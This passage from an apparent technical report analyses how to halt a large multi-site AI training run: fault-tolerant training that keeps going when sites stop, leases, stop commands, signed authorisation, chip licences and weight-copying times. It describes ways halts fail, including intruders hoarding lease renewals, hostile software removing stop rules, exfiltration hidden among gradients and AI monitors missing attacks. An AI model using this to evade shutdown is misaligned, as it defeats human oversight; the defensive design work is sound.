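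| Cut the grid supply, with backup power | Minutes on batteries, hours or days on generators | None until the backup runs out | None at first | Sudden drop in demand although the chips keep running |

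## What the other sites do when one site stops first

Sites rarely stop at the same moment, and an operator may be able to reach only some of them. The training method determines whether the remaining sites keep training. In strictly synchronous training, stopping any one site ends learning at all of them within seconds. With the newest methods, one of the example run's 23 sites would keep training even if the other 22 stopped.

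### When the run needs every site

In strictly synchronous training, no site can finish a step without the gradients from all the others. If one site stops while computing, its gradients never arrive, so the weights don't change again. If it stops during the exchange, just after passing on the last of its data, the others may complete one more update before stalling in the next step. In the example run, the last update comes at most a quarter of a second after the first site stops, and the other sites run out of work within about 5 seconds.

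Nobody has to send the other sites a command for this to happen. So if the aim is only to stop the model from learning, the fastest site counts and not the slowest:

**time until updates cease = detection + decision + the smallest value, over all sites, of (signal time + local stop time)**

An exchange already under way adds at most a quarter of a second to this. Stopping updates is also much more reliable than a full halt, because a single late site delays a full halt, while updates continue past a time limit only if all 23 sites miss it. That practically never happens unless the sites share a fault.

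The other sites stop training, but their chips stay powered and connected. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's communication software occupies only 4 of the 132 processing units on an H100 chip during an exchange, so a waiting chip is mostly idle. Anyone with access to the machines could give them other work, such as running or copying the model. They could also restart the run without the missing site. Even if nobody does, a scheduler may restart the job automatically once the software times out.

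This behaviour also matters when an operator stops the sites in groups to protect the grid. In a strictly synchronous run, the delay between groups allows at most one extra update, because the later groups can't train without the first. But once the first group stops and the others run out of work, demand falls at all 23 sites within about 5 seconds, so the grid loses nearly the whole load at once. To prevent this, the waiting chips would have to start running dummy calculations immediately to keep drawing power.

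A partial halt is even more effective under pipeline parallelism, where each site has only some of the model's layers. If one site stops, the others can't update or run the model unless one of them has a copy of the stopped site's layers.

### Systems that drop the missing site

Developers have good reason to remove this dependence. Salpekar and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting and reconnecting all the machines takes up to 10 of those minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for training.

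Their alternative divides the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. All the GPUs in a group are in the same building or part of it. When a GPU fails, the rest of the run goes through these steps:

1. The other groups wait up to 60 seconds for the missing gradients. An ordinary training step takes about 20.
2. The groups that are still working identify each other through a shared coordination service.
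3. Each group checks whether all its GPUs completed the exchange. If so, it applies the update. Otherwise, it discards its gradients and repeats the step.
4. The working groups continue training while the failed group restarts.

In a test with 98,000 GPUs, this system cut the pause after a failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful work to 80%. If the example run used it and treated each site as a group, an operator who stopped one site would have roughly three minutes to reach the others before they resumed training.

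Google uses a similar method. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) reports that the company trained that family of models synchronously across several data centres, and that hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. When this happens, the system drops the affected "slice" of chips and continues with the rest. Each interruption delays the run by tens of seconds, compared with 10 minutes or more if it waited for replacement machines, and the run keeps about 97% of its speed while the slice recovers. A slice is only part of a data centre. If the example run lost an average site, it would still have 22/23 of its chips, or about 96%.

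The run can still process the same amount of data per step after a site stops. *ElasWave* (2025) describes a system that divides a failed machine's share of the batch among the remaining machines. If three machines each process two examples at a time and one fails, the other two process three each, so the total remains six. In the example run, the 22 remaining sites would each take on about 4.5% more work, and a step would last 5 seconds instead of 4.8.

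All these systems handle a deliberate stop as a fault to repair. In Meta's system, a group that restarts reports its step number and, because it is behind, copies the current weights from a working group. It sends a gradient of zero for that step and then trains normally. So if a halted site restarts by mistake, it soon has the newest version of the model, even if the halt erased everything in its memory. Google used intact copies of the model to recover from faults while training its first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) credits these copies with raising the share of useful time in the largest run from 85% to 97%.

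A single program coordinated all the chips training Gemini 2.5, so an operator could in principle have stopped the whole run from that program.

### How long a site can train alone with DiLoCo

Low-communication training makes each site less dependent on the others even when nothing fails. In the original DiLoCo method, each site trains alone for H steps before the sites combine their results and start again from the updated model. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) uses a default H of 500. With steps of 5 seconds, a site in the example run could train for about 42 minutes before it needed the others. The tested values ranged from 50 to 2,000, which would give between 4 minutes and 2.8 hours. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 increased the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) by only 2.9%. These were small models, though, with at most 400 million parameters.

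The other sites could keep training beyond the 42 minutes. In the basic algorithm, each site needs results from all the others before it can start a new round, so it would wait if any were missing. But Douillard and colleagues also tested a version in which a site whose results didn't get through trained for another 500 steps from its own weights. Even when each site had a 50% chance of missing any exchange, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. A site programmed this way would keep training indefinitely after another site stopped. Each site also keeps its own optimiser data from one round to the next (*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, 2025), so it has what it needs to continue.

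Newer versions of DiLoCo mostly aim to keep the chips busy during exchanges. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. The version in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) applies the averaged result later, so the sites can compute while the data travels. Streaming DiLoCo still requires all sites to keep pace, so a lost site can stop the run.

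Decoupled DiLoCo removes that requirement. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports experiments in which the model has 24 fragments and each site exchanges one of them at every step. At the example run's pace, that would be an exchange every 5 seconds, compared with every 42 minutes in the original method. Yet the sites depend on each other less, because none of them waits for the result. Constant traffic between sites therefore doesn't show that stopping one would stop the rest.

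Google's researchers tested this version with simulated failures, assuming 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across the run. With the chips divided into eight groups, the run did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for synchronous training that drops failed slices. At least one group was training practically all the time. The models scored about as well as those trained without failures.

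Those results are good for a developer but bad for anyone relying on a partial halt. By default, the central program that merges the groups' results needs only one group to report. An average site in the example run has a complete copy of the model and about 160,000 GPUs, more than Meta used in its whole test. If a halt missed one such site, a very large training run would continue there.

Decoupled DiLoCo also lets a developer add sites during a run. One set of experiments temporarily raised the number of groups from 4 to as many as 16, to simulate spare computing power that is available only at certain hours. An operator therefore needs a list of sites that updates automatically, or a halt will miss those that joined recently.

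The table applies these results to the loss of one site in the example run. The pauses for the two fault-tolerant systems come from failures of units smaller than a site, so losing a whole site might take longer to handle.

| Training method | Shared model | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly synchronous | At most one more update | Wait after about 5 s |
| Synchronous, Google's system | Updates resume after tens of seconds | Continue at about 96% of total speed |
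| Synchronous, Meta's system | Updates resume after about 3 min | Continue at about 96% of total speed |
| Original DiLoCo, all sites required | No further updates | Train alone for up to 42 min, then wait |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | Updates continue | Continue without a pause |

### Runs on machines with independent owners

Low-communication methods also allow training over the public internet on machines that belong to many different people. By mid-2025, the startups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had each trained models with around 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents, according to Kryś and colleagues. The organiser of such a run can stop handing out work or merging results, but can't cut the power to other people's machines.

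Most networks of this kind still have a central server that merges the results or a central organisation that assigns the work. A fully peer-to-peer run would have neither. New machines could join without anyone's approval, and the others would check their work with cryptographic proofs. If some machines dropped out, even because a government had ordered them to stop, the network would reorganise itself and accept replacements, which would get their instructions from the remaining machines.

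Kryś and colleagues see this as a threat to a safeguard that exists even for models anyone can download. Running such a model on a large scale takes specialised chips, which are mostly in big data centres and cost more than most people can afford, so a government that wants to stop a dangerous model knows where to intervene. If thousands of owners could train or run the model together without a coordinator, the government would have no obvious place to intervene, and nobody would be clearly responsible.

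The main reply is that these methods reduce communication but not computing. Kryś and colleagues make this point themselves, and expect the largest technology companies to stay ahead because they have the most chips and can adopt any useful method that others invent. A frontier run would still need a great many chips, which are hard to hide in such numbers.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement under which owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 GPUs. Someone could try to evade this by linking many smaller clusters over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) simulates such runs and proposes also limiting each unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes of memory. MIRI estimates that this limit would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier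 run and require five times as many clusters. The organisers would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of locations. They would have trouble keeping every technician quiet, and inspectors who found one location might trace the others. The estimates extrapolate from published experiments to much larger runs than anyone has attempted this way.

This is a good argument that governments could find a large run, but finding it could take weeks. Knowing where the chips are shortens an emergency halt only if someone has already installed a way to stop them. But missing a few small clusters matters less than missing a few large sites. If a halt failed at 1% of 20,000 clusters, the 200 still running would have at most the computing power of 3,200 H100s.

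### How many missing sites to tolerate

A run that continues when any site fails loses less time to accidental outages, but an operator has to stop every site to end it. A developer can compromise by setting a quorum, the minimum number of sites that must take part in each update. With M sites and a quorum of K, updates end once M − K + 1 sites have stopped.

Suppose each site in the example run is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. The table shows how often too few sites would be available for an update.

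| Quorum | Time lost to ordinary outages | Sites an operator must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 21% | 1 |
| 22 | 2.2% | 2 |
| 21 | 0.15% | 3 |
| 20 | 0.008% | 4 |
| 1 | Almost none | 23 |

A quorum of 21 looks like a good choice. The run would lose less than four hours in 100 days to ordinary outages, compared with about 21 days if it needed every site, and stopping any three sites would still end the updates. Letting the run continue with a single site would save almost no additional time and would remove nearly all the benefit of a partial halt. Outages with a shared cause, such as a grid disturbance affecting several sites, would make the losses larger than those in the table.

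A high quorum has another drawback if some sites are slower than others. In a test of Decoupled DiLoCo on two types of chip, the speeds of the eight groups differed by more than 18%. When every merge required all eight, the faster groups were idle part of the time and useful work fell to 84%. With a quorum of one and a short extra wait for slower groups, useful work stayed at 100%, and the model was about as good.

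In low-communication training, a quorum for merging protects only the shared model, because the sites can go on updating their own copies. Each site also needs its own rule, such as stopping after 50 steps without a merge that met the quorum. At 5 seconds a step, local training would end after a little over four minutes. Whoever controls the training software could remove the rule, so it guards better against lost commands than against a hostile model or intruder.

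A developer can also have each site forward a stop command to all the others before shutting down, which takes milliseconds. A site that crashes sends no command, so the other sites keep training after a crash but stop after a deliberate halt, as long as the halted site can still contact them. The sites have to verify that the command is genuine, or anyone who broke into one of them could stop the whole run.

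## Choosing between a stop command, an expiring permission and a set stopping time

An operator can halt a run by commanding every site to stop immediately, by not renewing a permission that the sites need to compute, or by telling all the sites to stop at a set time. The choice matters most for a site that has lost contact, because a stop command won't reach it but an expiring permission will still stop it after a known delay.

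### Sending a stop command

A stop command works in these steps:

1. The trigger sends a signed command to every site over every available route, and repeats it every few milliseconds until the site acknowledges it.
2. Each site checks the signature, marks the run as one that must not restart, and stops.
3. Each site reports that it has stopped.

When the example run's ring is intact, a stop command reaches every site within 12 milliseconds, so nearly all the delay after the decision is the time each site takes to stop. But a site that doesn't receive the command keeps training. With two routes to each site and some shared causes of failure, at least one of the 23 sites would be unreachable in about 2.5% of halts. The figure could be higher in a real emergency, because an intruder who caused it may also have cut the link.

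No number of acknowledgements would solve this, as the two generals problem, a well-known thought experiment in computer science, shows. Two armies camp on hills with the enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together and lose if only one attacks. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. General A sends word to attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that the message arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. Now B won't attack without knowing that the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that, and so on.

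In *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* (1990), the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses give a short proof that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan works, and take the smallest number of delivered messages it needs. That number can't be zero, because B would then know nothing about the attack. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived. Since the two always attack together, the other general must attack even if it doesn't arrive. The plan would therefore work with one message fewer than the minimum, which is a contradiction, so no such plan exists.

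Halpern and Moses trace the difficulty to common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Attacking together requires common knowledge of the attack, and each delivered message adds only one level of "A knows that B knows". They prove that if messages may fail to arrive, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages.

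Halting a training run is easier than coordinating the generals' attack in one respect, because a site that stops alone loses only some computing time, not a battle. Each site should therefore stop on the first genuine command, without waiting to hear that the others will stop too. The operator still can't be certain that every site will stop, because a broken link loses every copy of the command, however often the trigger repeats it. Halpern and Moses also consider a weaker guarantee, that if one general attacks, the other will eventually attack too. If a general who hears nothing stays in camp, the only plans that meet even this guarantee are those in which neither general ever attacks.

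The proof of the two generals problem assumes that the generals do nothing if no message arrives. It no longer applies if silence means stop, as it does with an expiring permission. A set stopping time also avoids the problem, because everyone who can see the same clock has common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, without anyone sending a message.

### Letting a permission expire

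The idea of an expiring permission, or lease, comes from file storage. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) describe a server that gives a computer a lease on a file for, say, 10 seconds. During that time, nobody else can change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, other users have to wait only until the lease expires.

In a training run, the permission covers the right to compute. Suppose it lasts L = 10 seconds and a permission server renews it every 2 seconds:

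1. The server sends each site a signed renewal with an absolute expiry time, 10 seconds after the moment of issue.
2. The site checks the signature and keeps the latest expiry time it has received.
3. A timer at the site compares that time with the clock and stops the machines when it has passed.
4. To halt the run, the operator tells the server to issue no more renewals.

The time until the site has stopped, counted from the last issue, is then at most:

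**L + clock error + local stop time**

Clock error here means how far the site's clock may be behind the server's. With an error of 1 millisecond and breakers that open in a tenth of a second, the site stops no more than about 10.1 seconds after the last renewal was sent. The operator's decision comes up to 2 seconds after that renewal, so the site stops about 8 to 10 seconds after the decision. In the example run, this allows two or three more weight updates.

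This works even if no message gets through. After 10.1 seconds the operator can also treat a silent site as stopped, provided that the timer and the breakers worked. With a stop command, the operator can never assume that a site that doesn't answer has stopped.

The timer should run on a separate controller that can cut power to the racks and that the training software cannot access. A check inside the training program would also be slower. If the program checked the expiry time only between steps, a site in the example run could compute for another 4.8 seconds.

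### Why the countdown must not start on arrival

A simpler design would leave out the absolute expiry time and let each site compute for 10 seconds after a renewal arrives. This loses the guarantee, because the limit becomes:

**message delay + L + local stop time**

If a site counts a 10-second permission from the moment it arrives, any message delay postpones the stop, and that delay has no upper limit. A renewal delayed 3 seconds behind a batch of gradients lets the site compute until 13 seconds after issue. One delayed three minutes by a routing failure lets it compute, or start computing again, until 190 seconds after issue. With an absolute expiry time, the first renewal would arrive with 7 seconds left and the second would already have expired. Gray and Cheriton's formula for the time a holder can actually use also subtracts the message delay from the lease's term, along with an allowance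 for clock error.

Deliberate delay is worse. An intruder who controls the router in front of a site could pass on one renewal every 10 seconds and store the rest. The server issues 1,800 renewals an hour and the site needs only 360, so the intruder saves 1,440 each hour, enough for four more hours of computing after the server stops issuing them. Numbering the renewals would not help, because the intruder can deliver them in order.

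*PaxosLease Revisited* (Trencséni, 2026) describes a protocol in which several computers together grant a lease to one owner. Other computers that hear about the lease subtract an assumed maximum delivery time from its remaining time and count down from when the message arrives. Trencséni treats this countdown as a hint and allows it only where nothing depends on it, because the lease may already have expired or passed to someone else.

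### How accurate the clocks have to be

An absolute expiry time works only if the site's clock is roughly right. Clocks that synchronise over a network usually agree to within milliseconds, which hardly matters for a permission that lasts 10 seconds. But an ordinary quartz clock can gain or lose about 0.01% when nothing corrects it. A site that lost its time source for a day could be 8.6 seconds behind, and its permission would then last almost twice as long as intended. An intruder could also extend the permission by setting the clock back.

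The site can avoid both problems by requesting each permission and starting a timer when it sends the request. The request includes a fresh random number, which the server repeats in its signed reply, so an old reply can't be reused. Because the server can't reply before the site asks, a countdown of length L that starts at the request always ends no later than L after the server issues the permission. A slow reply leaves the site with less time to use the permission.

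An expiring permission needs clocks that run at nearly the right speed, but they don't have to show the same time. If ρ is the largest error in a clock's speed, *Nerio* (2011) shows that a computer that counts (1 − ρ) × L seconds on its own clock always finishes within L seconds of real time. For ρ = 0.01% and a 10-second permission, the site should count 9.999 seconds. *Bodega* (2025) also relies on clock speed errors being limited for its leases between data centres, and describes this as typically true of today's cloud services.

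An operator who times the permission on a separate clock has to wait slightly longer than its length, L, because the operator's clock may run fast while the site's runs slow. By Trencséni's formula, the wait is at least L × (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the maximum rate error of either clock. This gives 10.002 seconds if the site counts a full 10 seconds. The time the site takes to stop is added to this wait.

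Timers are not always enough when one computer takes over a lease from another. *LeaseGuard* (2025) uses timers for most of its database leases but needs synchronised clocks for these handovers, because two computers that began counting at different moments may calculate different end times. The same problem would arise if a training site passed its permission to a neighbour, so each site should get its permission directly from the server.

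### How often a healthy run would stop by mistake

The disadvantage of treating silence as an order to stop is that ordinary network faults can also stop a site. With L = 10 seconds and a renewal every 2 seconds, a site can miss three renewals in a row and keep running. If it misses a fourth, the next one arrives just after the permission has expired. An outage of more than 8 seconds always causes a false stop because it blocks at least four renewals. An outage of less than 6 seconds never does, and between 6 and 8 seconds it depends on when the outage begins.

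If each of the 23 sites had one outage a month lasting more than 8 seconds, the run would have a false stop about every 1.3 days (30/23), or about 77 in 100 days. If checkpoints were saved every 30 minutes and each false stop sent the whole run back to the last one, the lost work would be worth about $140 million.

A permission that lasts longer causes fewer false stops but delays a real one. The table's figures are based on a renewal every 2 seconds and exclude clock error and the time each site takes to stop.

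| L | Longest wait after the decision | Outage that always causes a false stop | Faults the site can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 10 s | Over 8 s | A few lost packets in a row, most brief satellite outages |
| 60 s | 60 s | Over 58 s | The longest Starlink outage in Fang and colleagues' measurements (31 s) |
| 200 s | 200 s | Over 198 s | A silent link failure with default router settings (about 180 s) |

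Gray and Cheriton also recommended leases of about 10 seconds, or 10 to 30 on slower networks, but their aim was to reduce traffic. A 10-second lease removed 90% of the messages their file server otherwise exchanged to keep copies of files up to date. In the example run, the server would send fewer than 12 renewals a second across all the sites, so the operator doesn't need a longer permission to reduce traffic. Its length should depend on the outages the operator has measured.

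Reducing false stops by other means is better than lengthening the permission, which would delay an emergency halt. If the server sends renewals over two routes and only a tenth of outages affect both, the example run has a false stop about every 13 days instead of every 1.3. The site can also respond in stages, first stopping the chips when the permission expires but keeping the weights in memory, then cutting the power only if no renewal arrives for another five minutes. Most false stops then last little longer than the outage. An operator who needs the power off quickly can't use this delay.

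The permission server is a weak point. If it fails, all 23 sites stop within seconds of each other, which is the worst case for the grid. If it keeps working but the operator loses contact with it, it goes on renewing permissions that the operator wants to withdraw. The server's own authority to renew permissions should therefore expire unless it is regularly renewed, for example by staff at the start of each shift.

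Using several servers to renew the permission makes an accidental stop less likely. If a site needs valid renewals from any three of five servers, two can fail without stopping the run, and the operator can halt it by reaching any three. A server that restarts may have lost its record of a halt order, so it should issue no renewals until a person allows it to. Trencséni's protocol has a similar rule, under which a restarted computer ignores all lease messages until any lease missing from its memory must have expired.

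Protocols for expiring permissions, or leases, are easy to get wrong. Trencséni re-examined PaxosLease, a protocol from 2012, with software that searches possible sequences of events for violations. Both the original description and two open-source programs based on it contained errors. In one sequence, a delayed message from before a restart let two computers hold the same lease at once. An equivalent error in a halt mechanism could leave a site running on a permission that the operator had withdrawn. Anyone who builds such a mechanism should check it the same way.

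### Setting a stopping time

A stop command reaches nearby sites before distant ones, so the sites stop at slightly different moments. The operator can remove most of this difference by naming a time:

1. The trigger chooses a stopping time T₀ late enough for the message to reach the farthest site first.
2. It sends "stop at T₀" to every site.
3. Each site keeps computing until its own clock shows T₀ and then stops. A site that receives the message after T₀ stops immediately.

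Halpern and Moses give the formula. If tₛ is the time of sending, D the longest possible message delay and δ the largest difference between two clocks, then:

**T₀ = tₛ + D + δ**

Sites that receive the message in time all begin to stop within δ of one another. Those that take longer to stop will finish later unless they start early enough to make up the difference.

In the example run, a message takes at most 24 milliseconds even if the ring is broken. With clocks that agree to within 1 millisecond, the stopping time T₀ can be 25 milliseconds after sending. To allow for lost packets, the trigger could send five copies 10 milliseconds apart, which moves T₀ to 65 milliseconds after the first copy is sent. If some sites might receive the message only through a geostationary satellite, all sites would have to wait at least a quarter of a second.

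The formula works only if messages never take longer than D to arrive. Halpern and Moses prove that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no exchange of messages can guarantee that all sites act within a fixed time of each other. A site that never receives the message keeps running, as it would with an ordinary stop command.

Stopping all sites at once is seldom worth a delay in an emergency, and a sudden 10-gigawatt drop in demand strains the grid. A simultaneous stop is more useful in an orderly shutdown. The sites can time it by training step, so that "stop after step 900,000" leaves every copy of the model in the same state. In synchronous training, naming the current step delays the stop by at most one step, or 4.8 seconds. If training stalls, the sites will never reach the named step, so the command should also include a stopping time.

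The operator can also give the sites a stopping time weeks in advance, such as the end of a period that a regulator has approved. An expiring permission also sets a stopping time, but the operator keeps postponing it.

### Triggers at each site

Some damage, such as the theft of the model's weights over a fast link, can happen before a remote command arrives. Equipment at the site can react sooner:

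1. A device watches something it can measure directly, such as outgoing traffic or an open cabinet.
2. If the measurement passes a fixed limit, the device cuts the network link or stops the machines without asking anyone.
3. It then warns the other sites and the operator, who decide whether to halt the whole run.

If a router in the example run detected such a theft and closed the link within 1 millisecond, about 6 terabits would have left, or half a percent of the model. Theft is hard to tell from normal work, though, because the sites send one another gradients at the links' full speed for about 190 milliseconds in every step, which is nearly as much data as a copy of the weights. A limit on volume alone would therefore stop every exchange. The router needs the schedule of exchanges so that it can close the link if data is sent at any other time. It would still miss a copy sent slowly,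 hidden among the gradients.

False alarms also add up across sites. If the trigger at each site misfired once a year, one of the 23 would misfire about every 16 days. An automatic trigger should therefore start with an action that is easy to reverse, such as closing a link or pausing the chips, and cut the power only if the danger requires it.

Some dangers need judgement, and developers have begun to use AI monitors to detect them. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes OpenAI's system as of September 2026. A monitoring model reads the reasoning of AI agents and alerts staff when one seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The example run would complete 375 steps in that time, but the rule at least makes a pause the default when staff are unsure.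 OpenAI says it wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases.

Such monitors miss many attacks. Axios reports a test at Anthropic in which a monitor had 10 chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. It caught only 8 of the attacks on every try and missed half of them on every try. Simple physical limits, such as circuit breakers, can't recognise a subtle attack either, but persuasion can't stop them from working.

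### Using the designs together

The operator doesn't have to choose one design. The best arrangement for most emergencies is a stop command backed by an expiring permission, with local triggers for dangers that are visible at one site. A site then stops when the command arrives or when its permission expires, whichever comes first:

**halt time = detection + decision + the largest value, over all sites, of (the smaller of signal time and remaining permission time + local stop time)**

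Remaining permission time includes clock error, and if a site never receives the command, its signal time is treated as infinite. In the example run, the command normally arrives within 12 milliseconds. If one site can't be reached, its permission expires and it stops after at most 10 seconds, plus clock error and local stop time. The other sites have stopped by then.

The designs can also interfere with each other. The operator has to stop renewing the permission at the same moment as it sends the stop command, because a site that missed the command but still received renewals would keep running. A site that has stopped on command must not restart when a late renewal arrives, and should wait for a person to restart it. A site whose permission merely lapsed can resume after a fresh renewal, because the renewal shows that the operator has not ordered a halt.

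The table gives the time from the decision until the site begins to stop. For the local trigger, that time starts when the device detects the danger.

| Design | Delay in the example run | Site out of contact | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Up to 12 ms | Keeps computing | No guarantee that every site stops |
| Expiring permission, L = 10 s | About 8 to 10 s | Stops within the same limit | Outages stop healthy runs |
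| Set stopping time | 25 ms or more | Keeps computing | All sites wait for the farthest |
| Local trigger | A few milliseconds | Still works | Can't detect dangers at other sites |

### Who may stop and restart the run

Sites have to check that each message comes from someone authorized to send it, usually with a digital signature. The sender creates the signature with a secret key, and each site checks it with the matching public key in well under a millisecond. The public key can't create signatures, so an intruder who takes over a site can't use its key to forge commands to the others.

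The signature should also cover the name of the run and a serial number. Otherwise someone could record a genuine stop command and resend it weeks later. An old renewal is harmless if it contains an absolute expiry time.

Stop commands and permission renewals should have separate keys, because forging them does different kinds of damage. A forged stop command could idle 3.7 million GPUs, which costs about $7.4 million an hour at $2 per GPU-hour, and the attacker could send it when the grid is already under strain. A forged renewal could keep a dangerous run going after the operator has tried to end it.

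Requiring approval from several people reduces the risk of malicious or mistaken use but takes time. If a computer in Virginia needs approval from computers in California and London, asking one after the other takes two round trips, or roughly 140 milliseconds, while asking both at once takes about 70. People are much slower, and some may not answer. Suppose each of three people independently has a 90% chance of responding within five minutes. The chance that at least one responds in time is 99.9%, but it falls to 97.2% for at least two and 72.9% for all three.

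It is sensible to let any one authorised person stop the run but require several to restart it. A mistaken stop costs money until they agree to restart, but requiring a second person to approve a stop could allow an irreversible theft of the weights while the operator looks for that person.

With an expiring permission, the parties approve continued computing rather than a halt. If each renewal needs signatures from K of N parties, the run stops when N − K + 1 of them refuse. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) suggests requiring, for instance, two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign each licence. With three regulators, a thief would need two of their keys to keep a run going, and no single regulator could stop the run.

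People can't sign a renewal every 2 seconds, but they can sign a longer authorisation, perhaps once a day, that allows the server to issue those renewals. A regulator could then end the run within a day by refusing to sign, while the operator could still end it within seconds.

### Building the permission into the chip

A timer in the data centre can stop the run even if the communication link is broken, but the owner can remove the timer. Several proposals would build the permission into the AI chips, so that a government or manufacturer could withdraw it even if the owner objected.

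The best-known proposal for an expiring permission is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. *Secure, Governable Chips* proposes an "operating license", a key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. A security module on the chip would stop it from working unless its licence and firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) were up to date. CNAS intended this more for export controls than for emergencies. For instance, a regulator could refuse to renew the licence of a smuggled chip, or of one whose owner rejected a required inspection.

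Petrie describes an expiring licence that manufacturers could introduce through a firmware update. Each licence is a small signed file that allows one named chip to run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. The chip checks the signature, records the licence as used, and counts down as it works. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about 6 to 12 days at 1 to 2 billion cycles a second.

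Twelve days is far too long for an emergency, because the example run would complete about 200,000 steps in that time, more than a tenth of the whole run. The count also advances only while the chip is in use, so a chip that has been idle for a month still has its full allowance. An owner who has saved up licences can continue for longer. Petrie suggests that regulators could demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue new ones.

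Refusing new licences might still disrupt a large run sooner than these figures suggest. If the chips' licences ran out at evenly spaced moments over 12 days, one of the example run's 3.7 million GPUs would stop about every 0.3 seconds. Training software would struggle to cope with such frequent failures. But a determined developer could plan for this by grouping chips whose licences ran out at about the same time.

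The chip's limited memory makes short licences difficult. To prevent anyone from using a licence twice, the chip has to keep a record of it that nobody can erase, and Petrie estimates that current chips may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits for this. If a chip could record 100 licences over a five-year life, each would have to last about 18 days. Petrie's alternative is for the chip to send a request containing random data and wait for a signed reply. Since the chip wouldn't need a permanent record of past licences, this method could in principle support licences lasting minutes or seconds. But the chips would need a reliable connection to the regulator, and every outage would risk a false stop.

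Other proposals leave the length of the licence open. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence for a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or works at reduced capacity. Only shutting down would count as a halt. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include licences in a plan for a worldwide "Compute Pause Button", along with export controls and a register of chips. They want to prevent training above an agreed amount of computing, which is a matter of policy over months or years. They acknowledge that some of the hardware isn't ready.

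*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes guarding against tampering by spreading thousands of security blocks of different designs throughout the chip, so that an attacker couldn't disable the licence check by defeating just one. Designing and manufacturing such chips would take years, and replacing the existing ones would take longer. A flaw in the blocks could also disable chips that their owners were using legitimately, although chip designers already manage this risk for many other components.

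Much of the necessary hardware exists. According to CNAS (2024), NVIDIA's training chips already contain secure cryptographic modules, and in November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and the startup Mithril Security used an Intel processor to demonstrate a related scheme for restricting unauthorised use of an AI model. Petrie concludes from NVIDIA's documentation that the H100 has the most important features for firmware licences, though perhaps not enough secure memory. But CNAS warns that manufacturers don't usually design these features to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated in January 2024 that leading companies would need between 18 months and four years to make them secure enough.

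The shorter of those periods has passed, and in September 2026 Axios still described licensed chips as a proposal, although versions of the underlying technology exist. A developer who wants an expiring permission today has to put the timer on the controllers that switch the power to the data centre's racks. This timer is enough to stop a run when the operator has lost contact with a site, but a government that doesn't trust the operator would also need inspectors or licensed chips.

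## Deciding which delay is worth shortening

A stop command reaches every site of the example run within 24 milliseconds, even if the ring is broken. People may need half an hour to decide to send it, and the danger may have begun a day before anyone noticed. The delay most worth shortening is the one during which the most harm can happen, which depends on the kind of harm the operator wants to prevent.

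### How much training happens before a halt

The table shows how much training the example run does during four delays. The figures are based on steps of 4.8 seconds, 1.1 billion tokens per step and a price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Delay | Possible cause | Steps | Share of the run | Tokens processed | Cost of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 ms | A command travels the full length of the fibre | 0.005 | Almost none | 5.5 million | $49 |
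| 30 s | A job uses its default grace period | 6 | 0.0003% | 7 billion | $62,000 |
| 30 min | Staff check an alarm | 375 | 0.02% | 410 billion | $3.7 million |
| 1 day | Nobody notices the danger | 18,000 | 1% | 20 trillion | $178 million |

If the worry is what the model might learn next, only the last row matters much. A model can pick up a particular ability faster than its average progress suggests, but even at ten times the average pace, half an hour of training would equal only 0.2% of the run.

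If a halt comes late, the developer can undo the extra learning by deleting the newest weights and going back to a checkpoint from before the trouble began. But nobody can take back weights that a thief has copied, or an attack that the model has already made on someone else's computers. An operator deciding how fast a halt must be should therefore look mainly at what can leave the sites.

### How long it takes to copy the weights

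One of the run's 6-petabit-per-second internal links can carry the model's 144 terabytes of weights in about 0.2 seconds, too fast for any person to react. But such a copy gives a thief very little by itself, because every site in the run already has the full model. The copy is dangerous if the other end of the link has machines that the halt doesn't reach, such as another company's servers in the same building.

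To get out of the run altogether, the weights have to pass through a connection to the outside world. A 100-gigabit connection would need 3.2 hours to carry them. A thief who controls several sites can do better, though, because each site can send a different part of the model. If all 23 sites have a 100-gigabit connection of their own, the whole model can leave in about 8 minutes. The capacity that counts is the total over all sites:

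**copying time = size of the weights / total outgoing capacity**

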